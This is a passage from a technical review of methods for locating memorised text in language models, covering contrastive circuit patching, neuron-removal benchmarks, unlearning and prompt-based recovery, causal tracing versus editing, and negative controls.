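The logit difference is the memorised token's logit minus the predicted token's, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which a given token ranks first. The sizes 14, 141 and 1,923 each occur twice, which suggests that the search used coarse steps and the counts are approximate.

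To test whether a circuit can recite text alone, researchers usually corrupt everything outside it. Judging by the reported scores, Lasy and colleagues instead corrupted the circuit's own edges when noising, and gave a score near 1 if the output matched that of a fully corrupted run. The high scores therefore show that corrupting these edges is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the circuits can recite text alone.

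Circuit size depends heavily on the choice of measure. With the same dataset, direction and edge scores, the decision circuit needs 141 edges to shift the logit difference but 3,769 to raise the memorised logit. A patch can shift the difference just by lowering the predicted token's logit. Accuracy is even easier to shift, since the memorised token only has to stop being the top prediction. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with more than 5% of the edges too noisy to test further, which ruled out both decision circuits found by denoising.

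They conclude that memorisation depends on compact circuits, but suggest that the 14-edge circuit may be only a critical part of a larger mechanism. A simpler explanation for its size is that the two inputs in a branch pair differ only in their last token, so a few edges that carry that token's identity into the rest of the model could be enough to switch the output from one branch to the other, whether or not the passage is memorised. Running the same search on branch pairs from non-memorised biographies would show how many edges an ordinary change of token requires.

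The method may also miss smaller circuits. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC for comparable faithfulness on a copying task in Pythia models. ACDC is a slower method that patches edges one at a time.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

The decision circuit transferred to the other dataset better than the branch circuits did. When Lasy and colleagues corrupted its 141 edges on branch pairs, the share of pairs in which the memorised token ranked first fell from 97% to just under 13%, slightly lower than in a fully corrupted run. On the decision pairs, full success would have raised the logit difference from −1.36 to 4.32. The 14-edge branch circuit raised it to 0.98, for a score of 0.41, and the 141-edge branch circuit raised it to 2.77, for a score of 0.73.

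Lasy and colleagues infer that the circuits that start a recitation can also maintain it, but that those that maintain it cannot start it. However, the test on the decision pairs is harder, because a patch has to favour one particular token over another. On the branch pairs, a patch only has to displace the memorised token, which almost any damage will do.

Even the partial success on the decision pairs looks like damage to the model. With the 14-edge circuit corrupted, the memorised token's logit fell from 11.66 to 8.68. The logit difference improved only because the predicted token's logit fell further, from 13.02 to 7.70. The average log-probabilities of the two tokens were then about −21 and −22, so other tokens must have been much more probable than either. With the 141-edge circuit, the memorised token's logit ended at 11.78, close to its starting value.

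Denoising provides better evidence for the authors' interpretation, because random damage is unlikely to bring a specific token back. When they put clean values into the decision circuit's 141 edges on branch pairs, the memorised token ranked first in 69% of cases, up from 13%, and with the 332-edge circuit it ranked first in 88%. Both circuits therefore carry information that leads to the memorised token. That information could again be the identity of the last token, since a model that behaves as if the text about the weightlifter ended in a full stop will continue with "He".

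In the reverse test, the faithfulness for denoising with the 14-edge branch circuit on the decision pairs should be −0.37, not the 0.38 given in the paper. The predicted token's logit was 8.06, below the corrupted value of 9.4, while the target was 13.02, so the patch moved the output in the wrong direction. Seth and colleagues report signed scores for this reason, after one of their own circuits produced a result below the corrupted baseline.

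### Suppression and induction in other domains

Lasy and colleagues also applied the circuits they found on Wikipedia to branch pairs from code, emails and web pages. Noising suppressed the memorised token in every domain. The last three columns, calculated from their results, give the minimum share of cases in which neither the memorised nor the predicted token ranked first.

| Source | Memorised token first: clean / 14 edges / 141 edges | Neither first: fully corrupted | Neither first: 14 edges | Neither first: 141 edges |
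|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 78% / 10% / 9% | 5% | 54% | 33% |
| Enron emails | 86% / 20% / 3% | 1% | 19% | 39% |
| Common Crawl | 91% / 4% / 5% | 12% | 78% | 50% |

The paper concludes that mechanisms for preventing memorisation transfer across domains, and suggests that they may work by promoting alternative tokens. The last columns fit a less specific explanation that seems more likely, namely that mixing values from two inputs disrupted the prediction. On Common Crawl, corrupting 14 edges made the model choose some third token at least 78% of the time, compared with at least 12% when every edge was corrupted. If the patch had cleanly switched the model from the memorised path to the other one, the predicted token would have replaced the memorised one.

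Inducing memorised output was harder. On Common Crawl, denoising the 14-edge circuit raised the share of memorised tokens ranked first from 5.2% to only 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that induction depends on context and that the mechanisms differ between domains.

Their larger circuit, the 141-edge decision circuit, weakens that conclusion. It doubled the share on Common Crawl to 47.4%. It did not fully restore the memorised token on Wikipedia either, as the scores below show. These scores apply the faithfulness formula first to the memorised token's accuracy and then to the predicted token's accuracy, the measure the authors used.

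| Source | Circuit | Memorised token first: corrupted / patched / clean | Score from memorised token | Score from predicted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 141 edges | 13% / 69% / 97% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| GitHub code | 14 edges | 10% / 31% / 78% | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| GitHub code | 141 edges | 10% / 50% / 78% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Enron emails | 14 edges | 20% / 23% / 86% | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Enron emails | 141 edges | 20% / 52% / 86% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
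| Common Crawl | 14 edges | 5% / 24% / 91% | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Common Crawl | 141 edges | 5% / 47% / 91% | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The larger circuit scores 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.48 to 0.59 elsewhere when measured by the memorised token. This is a moderate decline, and much of the failure to induce memorised output was already present on Wikipedia. The predicted-token scores don't show this failure, because a patch scores well for removing the predicted token even when the memorised one doesn't replace it.

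Lasy and colleagues found that recitation is easy to suppress, which they think conflicts with the finding by Stoehr and colleagues that memorised passages are harder to corrupt than others. They propose that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is stored more widely. They may be right, but both findings could also hold in a model with a single mechanism, because the studies made different comparisons. Lasy and colleagues compared suppressing recitation with inducing it, whereas Stoehr and colleagues compared disrupting memorised text with disrupting other text.

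### Other replacement values

If a circuit controls recitation, disabling it by replacing its activations with other values should also affect recitation. Lasy and colleagues tried zeros and average activations from the clean or corrupted inputs.

| Circuit and test | Value from the paired input | Zeros | Clean average | Corrupted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, noising: logit difference | 4.1 | 1.04 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
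| Decision, denoising: predicted logit | 7.6 | 10.70 | −1.05 | −1.22 |
| Branch, noising: memorised token first | 11.25% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Branch, denoising: predicted token first | 8.5% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

They describe the results as poor and conclude that the circuits depend heavily on the specially made pairs. They attribute this to activations unlike any the model normally processes.

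In the first row, the faithfulness formula gives 0.96 for the paired input and 0.42 to 0.65 for the other values, so with those values the decision circuit lost much of its effect but not all of it. In the second row, the paired input failed, because 7.6 is below the corrupted value of 9.4, and zeros came closer to the target of 13.02. In the branch rows, accuracies near zero probably mean that the model stopped producing sensible text, though they would count as success if the aim were only to remove a token.

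Circuits found by patching often perform poorly when the rest of the model is set to zero. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B for the task of choosing the right name. The circuit scored 1.00 when they replaced the values outside it with values from paired inputs, but only 0.35 when they set them to zero.

The replacement value partly defines what the circuit has to do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows this with a tiny, fully understood model that computes the proportion of x's in a text so far. One of the model's edges carries only the position of each token. Replacing the edge's value with one from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so the edge is not counted as part of the circuit. It is counted when the value is replaced with zeros, because that removes the positions and breaks the model.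 Similarly, patching in a branch pair treats everything the two inputs share as background. The circuit that collapses under zeros and averages may therefore be a real but incomplete part of recitation, or it may only transmit the difference between two particular inputs.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Lasy and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of edges, which had faithfulness close to zero. This rules out that any 141 edges would work, but it doesn't show that another sample of memorised passages would lead to the same edges.

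Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this kind of stability on standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole discovery process on each sample. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 14-edge circuits that share seven edges would score 7/21, or 0.33. The circuits varied substantially with the sample, the wording of the prompts and the method's settings. Approximation did not cause all of this variation, since exact patching effects in GPT-2 small also differed widely between inputs.

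Wording is a particular concern for memorised text. *Demystifying Variance* found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no edges, although every template posed the same grammatical problem. The printed examples from Lasy and colleagues are mostly short biographies of athletes. A circuit found on them may be specific to that template, and averaging over a wider mix of passages could combine several circuits into one that describes none of them well.

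Some evidence suggests that memorisation shares circuits with ordinary computation. *Reason to Rote* used edge attribution on models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems, and found that the circuit for the memorised answers often contained the circuit for solving new problems. If verbatim recitation works the same way, many edges in a memorisation circuit will also matter for text the model has never seen.

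No one has yet directly compared the two main localisation results for GPT-Neo 125M. Lasy and colleagues chose this model partly to compare their findings with those of Stoehr and colleagues, but their paper gives the number of edges in each circuit without listing the heads and layers those edges connect. Since their code and data are public, a researcher could rerun the search on resampled pairs and count how often edges to or from head 2 of layer 1 appear.

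## Testing what a located component shows

A component can store a passage, trigger its recall or only respond to it, and each role needs a different test. It is easy to test for one of these roles and mistakenly report that the component plays another.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What contrastive pairs can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The component's activity differs between memorised and non-memorised text | Measurements on both groups, with confounds matched | All of it |
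| Changing the component changes the output on this passage | A patch or removal, and the resulting change in the logits | All of it, if the researcher patches between the two inputs |
| The recitation needs the component | Removal or noising stops the recitation, whichever replacement value the researcher uses | Evidence for the prompts in the dataset |
| The component is enough for the recitation | Restoring it in a corrupted run brings back the passage, not just one token | Evidence about whatever differs between the two inputs |
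| The component serves memorised text and little else | Removal spares other text that is equally predictable | Some of it, but the test also needs text from outside the pairs |
| The component's weights store the text | A known storage site, or a comparison of weights with and without exposure to the text | None of it |

The order is only approximate. The Nobel Peace example showed that a component can be needed without being enough, and the reverse is also possible. Input embeddings are needed for every recitation, but the model also uses them for all other text. Weights that store a passage may have no effect until another component triggers them.

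The evidence for head 2 of layer 1 in GPT-Neo 125M mainly supports the weakest claim. Stoehr and colleagues found large gradients in the head and a preference for rare words. They also changed weights in an experiment described below, but they chose those weights from the whole model, so the result does not show what this head does by itself.

### Writing a sentence into known weights

A claim about storage is easiest to test where researchers already know the answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such cases by writing sentences into weights of their own choosing. They worked with the neurons of the MLP layers. Each neuron has an activation $h_i$ and a fixed vector $v_i$, and the layer's output is

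$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the training data of their models ended. For each sentence they made a separate copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of the vectors $v_i$ at random from all layers, and trained only those until the model had learned the sentence almost perfectly. Five localisation methods then had to name the neurons:

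- **Activations** scores neurons by how active they are on the sentence.
- **Integrated gradients** scores them by how sensitive the output is to each activation, averaged along a path from zero to its actual value.
- **Zero-Out** removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss rises.
- **Slimming** and **Hard Concrete**, both adapted from network pruning, learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still produce the sentence. The neurons that stay on are the answer.

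All five methods did far better than random choice, and the two pruning methods did best. In three of the four models tested, Hard Concrete found over 80% of the right neurons when it selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. Selecting the same number at random would find about 0.5% of the right ones.

This is a strong result, but it leaves many false positives. GPT2-XL has 6,400 neurons per layer. If 0.1% of them hold the sentence, a layer contains about six correct neurons. Selecting 0.5% of the layer gives 32 neurons, and at 80% recall about five of them are correct. Removing all 32 would mostly remove neurons unrelated to the sentence.

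The test is also easier than the real problem, because the memory had to fit into a small set of weights, whereas ordinary training can spread a passage over every weight in the model. All the methods did better with 0.1% of the vectors than with 1%, and Chang and colleagues suggest that more concentrated information is easier to find. The scoring may be slightly too strict, though, because some of the trained vectors may have changed without contributing much to the sentence.

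### Removing neurons from a naturally memorised passage

Chang and colleagues' other benchmark uses passages that models memorised in their original training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the benchmark measures the effect of setting the chosen neurons' activations to zero. The method should make the model forget the target passage while leaving other memorised passages and random text alone. These are the results for GPT2-XL after removing 0.5% of the neurons in each layer:

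| Method | Fall in correct tokens, target passage | Fall in correct tokens, other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity, random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.11 |
| Slimming | 57.8 points | 6.4 points | 0.17 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 points | 3.4 points | 0.05 |
| Activations | 29.5 points | 4.7 points | 0.16 |
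| Random neurons | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.03 |

The methods ranked in much the same order as in the first benchmark, which suggests that both benchmarks measure the same ability. The random row shows that removing this many neurons does little harm in itself, so the losses on the target passage come from the choice of neurons. Randomly pruning attention heads did stop most recitation, but that experiment removed over a third of the heads.

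Zero-Out did worse than the pruning methods even though it ranks neurons by the effect of removing them. It removes neurons one at a time, and the effect of removing a group does not follow from the effects of removing each one alone. The same problem could affect any circuit that researchers assemble from individually scored edges.

None of the methods isolated a single passage. In Pythia 6.9B, raising the share of neurons removed by Hard Concrete from 0.1% to 0.5% nearly doubled the damage to the target, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, but almost quadrupled the damage to other memorised passages, from 3.8 to 14.7 points. The additional neurons were therefore much less specific to the target than the first 0.1%.

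The collateral damage occurred among similar texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address also disrupted other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest either that the method is imprecise or that the model uses shared neurons to memorise related texts. Alternatively, the neurons might handle the format of addresses in general, memorised or not. Measuring perplexity on random text would probably not reveal this, because few random passages contain addresses. A set of invented addresses would be a better control.

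Chang and colleagues also compared removing about 300 neurons from one layer of GPT2-XL with removing the same number spread over 47 layers. Spreading the removal erased more of the target than removing neurons from any single layer except layer 1, and removal from layer 1 also badly damaged other passages. They conclude that the memory is distributed. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because the spread removal takes only the six or so highest-scoring neurons in each layer, while the single-layer removal takes roughly the top 300.

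### Natural text is harder to isolate than random strings

A method that works on artificial strings may fail on ordinary prose. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on two sets of children's stories. Both sets contained 20,000 stories that appeared once. One set also contained 100 ordinary stories that appeared 128 times each, while the other contained 100 repeated stories with random tokens attached. The researchers then used pruning and integrated gradients to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text.

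Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively but was much less successful with the natural stories. With both methods, removing memorised natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that models memorise natural text partly with the same components they use for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified linear model and under certain assumptions, that training does not reach a solution that separates memorisation from general language ability.

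Part of the contrast may come from the measure of forgetting, which is the rise in loss on the repeated text. Forgetting a random string can raise the loss by a large amount, because a model that has never seen the string predicts it very badly. A simple story would still be fairly easy to predict even if the model had completely forgotten it. The damage to new stories is better evidence because it does not have this problem.

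Ghosal and colleagues tried to force the separation during training by letting repeated stories update only one set of MLP neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other stories update only the rest (the general neurons). The resulting model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one, and removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still. The general neurons had learned while the memorisation neurons were active, and had come to depend on them. Knowing exactly which neurons learned a text is therefore not enough to remove it without harming the model's other predictions.

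Their own method, which gives the paper its name, works better. It keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and treats the rest as a pool, from which it activates a fixed selection for each text. This protects each text's selection from most updates caused by other texts. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool. In the small models, this raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them, with little increase in the loss on new stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, it closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated and unseen text.

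Models trained this way could be used to test contrastive methods. A researcher could build pairs from the repeated stories, run a patching experiment with the pool switched on, and check how many of the neurons located for each story are among those selected for it. Unlike Chang and colleagues' sentences, the stories would be natural text learned alongside the rest of the training data. However, the selected neurons would be an incomplete reference, since the shared neurons also retain some of the memory.

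### Changing only the located weights

Stoehr and colleagues tested their gradient scores by training GPT-Neo 125M to unlearn memorised passages. They used the contrastive objective from the previous section and updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. For comparison, they updated all the weights in one run and a random 0.1% in another. Updating the high-gradient weights caused the most forgetting of memorised passages and the least change to other passages, while updating random weights barely worked.

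They take this as evidence that the located weights are meaningful for memorisation. But the random weights are a weak control. The optimiser they used, Adam, initially moves each weight by about the same amount $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The first step therefore changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

where $S$ is the set of weights being updated and $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$. Choosing the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible for any text, including text the model has not memorised. If the chosen gradients are on average 50 times the size of random ones, the first step has about 50 times the effect.

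A stricter control would update the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients on a non-memorised passage of the same genre. If those weights worked nearly as well, the experiment would have located weights that strongly influence that kind of text. The researchers could also draw the random weights from the same matrices as the selected ones, which would show whether the individual weights matter or only the layers they are in.

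They also tried to replace each memorised continuation with the alternative the model wrote after a change to the prefix. This was harder than unlearning. Many changes can stop a recitation, since a single wrong token is enough, but only a few will produce a particular new text.

### Asking again with a different prompt

If an intervention has removed a passage from the weights, no prompt should bring it back. Huang and colleagues used the shifted and reworded prompts described earlier to test this for three ways of unlearning passages from GPT-Neo 125M: gradient ascent, which trains all the weights to make the passage less likely; Stoehr and colleagues' sparse version of it; and Chang and colleagues' neuron removal.

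| Method | Tokens reproduced, original prompt | Best result with a shifted prompt | Best result with a similar word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron removal | 4 | 14 | 11 |

These are averages out of 50 tokens. For the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. After gradient ascent, the model garbled a long hexadecimal code in one passage when given the original prompt, but wrote it correctly when the prompt began a few characters later.

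A model could not produce a code like that by luck, even with about 1,000 prompts per passage, so it must still have held the information. For sparse fine-tuning, this means the passage was stored at least partly outside the altered weights or could still be recovered from them. In many cases, the training had stopped one prompt from retrieving the passage without removing the passage from the model.

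Some of the shifted prompts include up to 20 tokens of the continuation. Recovery from those prompts could mean that the unlearned model has lost the ability to start the passage but can still continue it. The prompts with a similar word include none of the continuation, but they recovered almost as much.

Neuron removal performed better, but the model often responded to altered prompts with repetitive text, so the model's low scores may reflect general damage to the model rather than precise removal. In this set-up, removing 0.1% of neurons reduced accuracy by 25 points on the target passages and 9 points on others.

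Altered prompts would also improve tests that do not involve unlearning. If removing a head stops the model from reciting a passage after one prompt, but not after the same prompt with a synonym swapped in, the head is needed for the first prompt. Showing that it is needed for the passage requires the same result across many prompts.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Many researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on single facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its subject. For a prompt about where the Space Needle is, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some MLP outputs brought the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect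 would be 0.5.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) measured the tracing effect around each of several layers for 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. It then used ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix, to install a false answer at the same layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

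Those percentages also reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, three more editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact. Across these experiments, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variance. That maximum came from an artificial task in which the edit, like tracing itself, had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

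Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model on a given prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Whether an edit works at the traced location therefore neither confirms nor refutes that location.

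Chang and colleagues respond by separating the two questions. They use injected sentences to test whether a method finds the right weights, which doesn't require a successful edit. In their removal test, they set activations to zero instead of training new weights. This makes it harder to override a memory stored elsewhere, but removing a component that only passes the memory along would still look like success.

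Stoehr and colleagues respond that localisation did inform editing in their experiment, because editing the selected weights worked and editing random ones did not. This answers only part of the objection by Hase and colleagues, who argue that success at the suggested location does not show that other locations would do worse. Randomly scattered weights do not represent those other locations well. A better test would be to run the same unlearning on the high-gradient weights of each layer in turn and check, for each passage, whether it works better in layers with higher gradient scores.

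The gap might be smaller for memorised passages than for facts. ROME installs one new answer, which a single strong signal can do, but a passage depends on dozens of separate predictions. However, the recoveries in Huang and colleagues' experiment suggest that overriding is also a problem for passages.

### Negative controls for an intervention

An intervention that harms recitation is informative only if the researcher also knows its effect on text that should not depend on memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* includes such a control in a study of test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on some mathematics benchmarks even when its training rewards are random or wrong, probably because it had already seen the questions. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. They used LiveMathBench, a benchmark the model is not thought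 to have seen, as the uncontaminated control.

They located the retrieval of leaked answers in the MLP layers at depths 18 to 20, with layers 21 and 22 adapting the signal. To test this, they put the original model's weights back into parts of the tuned one. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 98% | 88% |
| Tuned, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
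| Tuned, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in all conditions. This is stronger evidence against general damage to the model's mathematical ability than perplexity on ordinary text, the usual check, because the control questions require the same kind of work.

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the effect but do not account for all of it. They were also not enough by themselves, since keeping the tuned weights only in these layers gave 42% accuracy on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%. The paper describes the layers both as primary storage and as a trigger for partly distributed retrieval, and the second description fits these results better.

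The original model's score of 78% is odd, since the researchers chose these questions because that model got them wrong. The discrepancy could arise if the model samples different answers on different runs. If so, many of the questions may be borderline cases that the tuned model would get wrong again after almost any change to it. The ideal control would be uncontaminated questions that also went from wrong to right during the same training, and this study's control may not closely match that ideal.

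The paper also describes a version of the intervention that acts only when a classifier detects a leaked question. It lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 100% to 85% and left LiveMathBench unchanged. The LiveMathBench result is not evidence about the located neurons, because the classifier flagged no questions there and the intervention was never applied. Scaling the neurons up or down on every question was a more useful check. At layer 18, this changed accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by about 4 points in the expected directions and had no consistent effect on the clean one.

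For verbatim text, the equivalent control is the non-memorised text discussed earlier, which is just as predictable. Researchers should remove the located components at the same strength and test the model on this text and on other memorised passages. They should also remove an equal number of random components from the same layers. These comparisons would test whether the located components are used for memorised text and little else.

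### Why studies point to different places

The reported locations of memorised text look contradictory, but the studies searched different parts of different models.

| Study | Parts examined | Main evidence | Location reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Attention and MLP weights | Gradients, fine-tuning | Lower layers, especially one attention head |
| Eichin and colleagues | All weights | Weight changes in training, removal | Lower layers |
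| *Guess or Recall?* | Attention patterns only | Classifiers | Last layers for recalled text, lower layers for guessed text |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention heads only | Removal | Mostly early to middle layers, differing by model family |
| Chang and colleagues | MLP neurons only | Removal | Spread over many layers |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention and MLP layers | Patching, partial training | Spread over tokens, with a few distinctive low layers |
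| *Spurious Rewards Paradox* | Attention and MLP layers | Patching, resetting weights | MLP layers 18–20 |

A study can find memorisation only in the components it examines, whether those are MLP neurons or attention heads. This explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether memorisation is located in attention or MLP layers. *Guess or Recall?* acknowledges that its classifiers locate memorisation only indirectly. Its results support the claim that activity differs in the last layers, but the memorised text could still be stored in lower ones.

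Huang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of attention and MLP layers. Their model with frozen attention, described earlier, memorised about 40 tokens of a frequently repeated sequence, around 80% of what a fully trainable model memorised. They conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for memorisation. But the MLP layers contain 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so training only the attention heads also leaves a model with less capacity. And a model that has to store text in its MLP layers may store it differently from one that can use all its weights.

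The type of text also has a large effect on which heads matter. Chen and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recitation changed. They listed the most important 20% of heads for passages of different kinds. In Pythia 12B, the lists for two passages of the same kind shared about four fifths of their heads. The lists for two different kinds shared about a quarter, compared with the fifth expected by chance. Studies of code and of prose could therefore find almost unrelated sets of heads in the same model and both be correct.

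A few heads were important for almost every kind of text, and Chen and colleagues suggest these may relate to memorisation itself. However, they ranked the heads only on memorised passages, so the shared heads may be ones the model needs to produce any text. The differences between kinds of text could similarly reflect how the model processes any code or legal prose. Repeating the removals on non-memorised text of each kind would distinguish these explanations.

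Model family also contributes to the disagreement. The distribution of important heads over layers was very similar among Pythia models of different sizes but differed between families. In OLMo 2 13B, some of the widely shared heads were in the middle and later layers, while in Pythia 12B their number fell steadily after the early to middle layers. Much of the evidence for lower layers comes from GPT-Neo and Pythia, both trained on the Pile.

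Allowing for these differences, the evidence for lower layers is moderately good. Gradients, cross-model patching and head removal all point to them, in several models. But lower layers feed everything above them, so damage there disrupts many kinds of output, as Chang and colleagues found when they removed neurons from layer 1. The evidence that these layers are needed is therefore stronger than the evidence that they serve memorised text in particular. Researchers would have to apply several of these methods to the same passages in the same model to settle how much of the remaining disagreement is real.

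### Locations that move with further training

A location is also specific to one version of a model. The original Qwen model could already answer many of the leaked questions with its own weights in layers 18 to 20. After tuning, putting random values in those layers cut accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions to 34%, compared with 78% for the original model. Comparing the two versions locates what the tuning changed, but the answers themselves may have been stored elsewhere since the original training.

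Ghosal and colleagues measured the loss on repeated stories with the pool of memorisation neurons switched off, and found that it first fell and later began to rise within a single training run. The shared neurons had apparently learned some of each story early and then lost it, while the protected neurons kept it. In their forced-separation experiment, by contrast, removing the memorisation neurons harmed general prediction more the longer training continued.

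Researchers who locate a passage in a base model should repeat the test after any fine-tuning and before they remove anything. They should also recheck the pairs, because the tuned model may no longer recite the same passages or diverge from them at the same token.
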